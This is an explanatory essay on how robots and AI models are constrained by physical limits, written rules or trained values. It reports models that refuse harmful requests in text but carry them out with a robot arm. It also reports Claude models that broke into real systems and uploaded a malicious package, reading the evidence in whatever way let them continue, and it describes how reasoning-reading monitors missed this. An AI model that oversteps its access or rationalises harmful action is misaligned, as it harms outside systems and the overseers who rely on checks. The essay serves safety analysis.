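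Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so complying isn't obviously wrong. The large change in behaviour is more worrying. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of the harmful requests in text and none of them on the real robot. The experiment used only one wording for each task, so the exact percentages could change with different phrasing, but a drop from 100% to zero would be hard to explain by wording.

A smaller experiment suggests that the model focuses on the mechanics of a task while carrying it out. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a cheap robot arm attempted a hazardous task in all 15 trials. When the researchers asked it about the same scene, its answers identified the harm and who was at risk every time. While it was acting, its output mentioned the harm in 3 of 464 steps and otherwise mostly discussed grasping and joint movements.

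The model completed the harmful task in only four of those trials. In the other 11, the arm fumbled it, so clumsiness prevented more harm than the model's trained values did. This is a kind of physical incapacity, but nobody designed it, and it will disappear as robot arms improve.

Models that produce movements directly have even fewer ways to refuse. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, explains that such a model outputs only actions and can't refuse in words. The researchers count it as declining if the gripper stays within 3 centimetres of its starting point and touches nothing. Models can also be unsafe despite high success rates. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a test in which models that completed more than 90% of their tasks behaved unsafely in 18 to 28% of attempts.

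### A false belief and a missing barrier

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. No robots were involved, but the cases show what can happen when trained values and an outside barrier fail together. The instructions for the models' hacking exercises described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected.

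In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database with login details leaked by one of those systems. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated.

In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to this mistaken belief. In the later investigation, researchers replayed the case with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had also been reckless.

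In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. In another, a research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most replays it carried on.

The missing barrier was at least as important. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environment had been cut off as intended. Everyone involved relied on isolation that wasn't there, much as the staff at Białystok relied on a broken interlock. The isolation depended on settings, so in the terms used for robots it was a written rule. An unplugged cable would have been a physical limit that anyone could have checked by looking.

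The same confusion could easily arise in robots, because engineers often train and test robot models in simulators. Sun and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated and real arms the same controls. A model that has learned that nothing in a simulator can get hurt must reliably detect when it is no longer in a simulator.

Using a second model to monitor the first may help less than expected. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

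### Comparing the three kinds of constraint

| | Physical limit | Written rule | Trained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must know | Nothing while running | Whatever the rule mentions, such as a distance | What things are and what will happen to them |
| How it fails | Wear, wrong placement, a changed tool | Bad measurements, software faults, missing cases | Misjudgement, or going ahead despite the danger |
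| How to verify it | Measure the worst case | Prove the program, then test its assumptions | Sample many situations |
| Unforeseen harm | Blocks it if it needs more strength, speed or reach than the robot has | Blocks it only if the rule happens to apply | May recognise it |
| Misuse | Holds for any user who leaves the hardware alone | Holds until somebody changes the software, but ignores the user's purpose | May refuse, unreliably |
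| Cost in usefulness | The robot permanently loses the ability | Slower work and unnecessary stops | Wrong refusals |

The approaches differ most in how well they can be verified. A laboratory can measure a robot's hardest push directly. Engineers can prove that a filter's formula works, although they still have to test the camera and the brakes. With a trained model, they can only test samples of its behaviour. Showing with 95% confidence that a model obeys harmful commands less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Those tests also have to resemble real use, since a perfect record in text would not have helped anyone predict how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved with a robot arm.

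Software updates widen this gap. A company that replaces the model in its robots has to repeat the sampling, but the maximum force a robot can push with stays the same as long as its motors and gears do. The Therac-25 accidents came from the opposite change, in which the manufacturer kept old code but removed the hardware interlocks.

Protections against misuse are harder to rank. A robot's physical weakness protects people equally well whether a violent owner or a thief controls it, but either of them can still use it to steal a wheelchair or spy on somebody in the shower. Only trained values let a robot recognise that a gentle, slow action is cruel, but they are also the only protection that a clever user can try to argue the robot out of.

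A physical limit is most inconvenient when a robot occasionally needs the ability it lacks. The owner of a weak robot can't make it temporarily stronger to move a sofa. A written rule can make exceptions, such as allowing full speed in an empty room, but that exception is safe only if the room is really empty. Trained values can in principle restrict only the harmful act, which is why companies that want general-purpose robots find them attractive.

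### Where each kind is strongest

The case for physical limits is strongest when doing harm takes more strength, speed or reach than doing the work. A robot can fold laundry without being strong enough to break a jaw. Its owner loses almost nothing by limiting its strength, and the limit still works if the model, the filter and the camera all fail at once. The case is weaker for a robot that uses a scalpel or a clip applier, because the ability that makes it useful also makes it dangerous.

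Written rules work best when the danger is easy to measure and the robot sometimes needs the restricted ability. Distance to a person is easy to measure, for example, and a factory arm should move fast when it is alone and slowly when somebody approaches. A filter is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it can run on its own computer, so a bad plan from the language model doesn't affect it. It still fails the worst-command test, but a small program that handles one well-defined danger is much less likely to be wrong than a model that handles all of them.

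Trained values are most useful where the same movement can help or harm depending on its target. In the live demonstration of Sermanet and colleagues' system, the user asked whether to use a knife on what was on the chopping board. The model approved when it was a banana, but objected when it was a hand and advised moving the hand off the board.

Values are also the only kind of constraint that can make a robot step in to help, as with the child and the pill. Stepping in by mistake does fairly little harm. A grandmother who gets a false alarm loses a minute, and a surgeon loses little more than that checking a clip the robot wrongly objected to. But if the robot wrongly approves a clip, the patient may need another operation, so a model with today's error rates is much safer as an extra source of objections than as the only source of approval.
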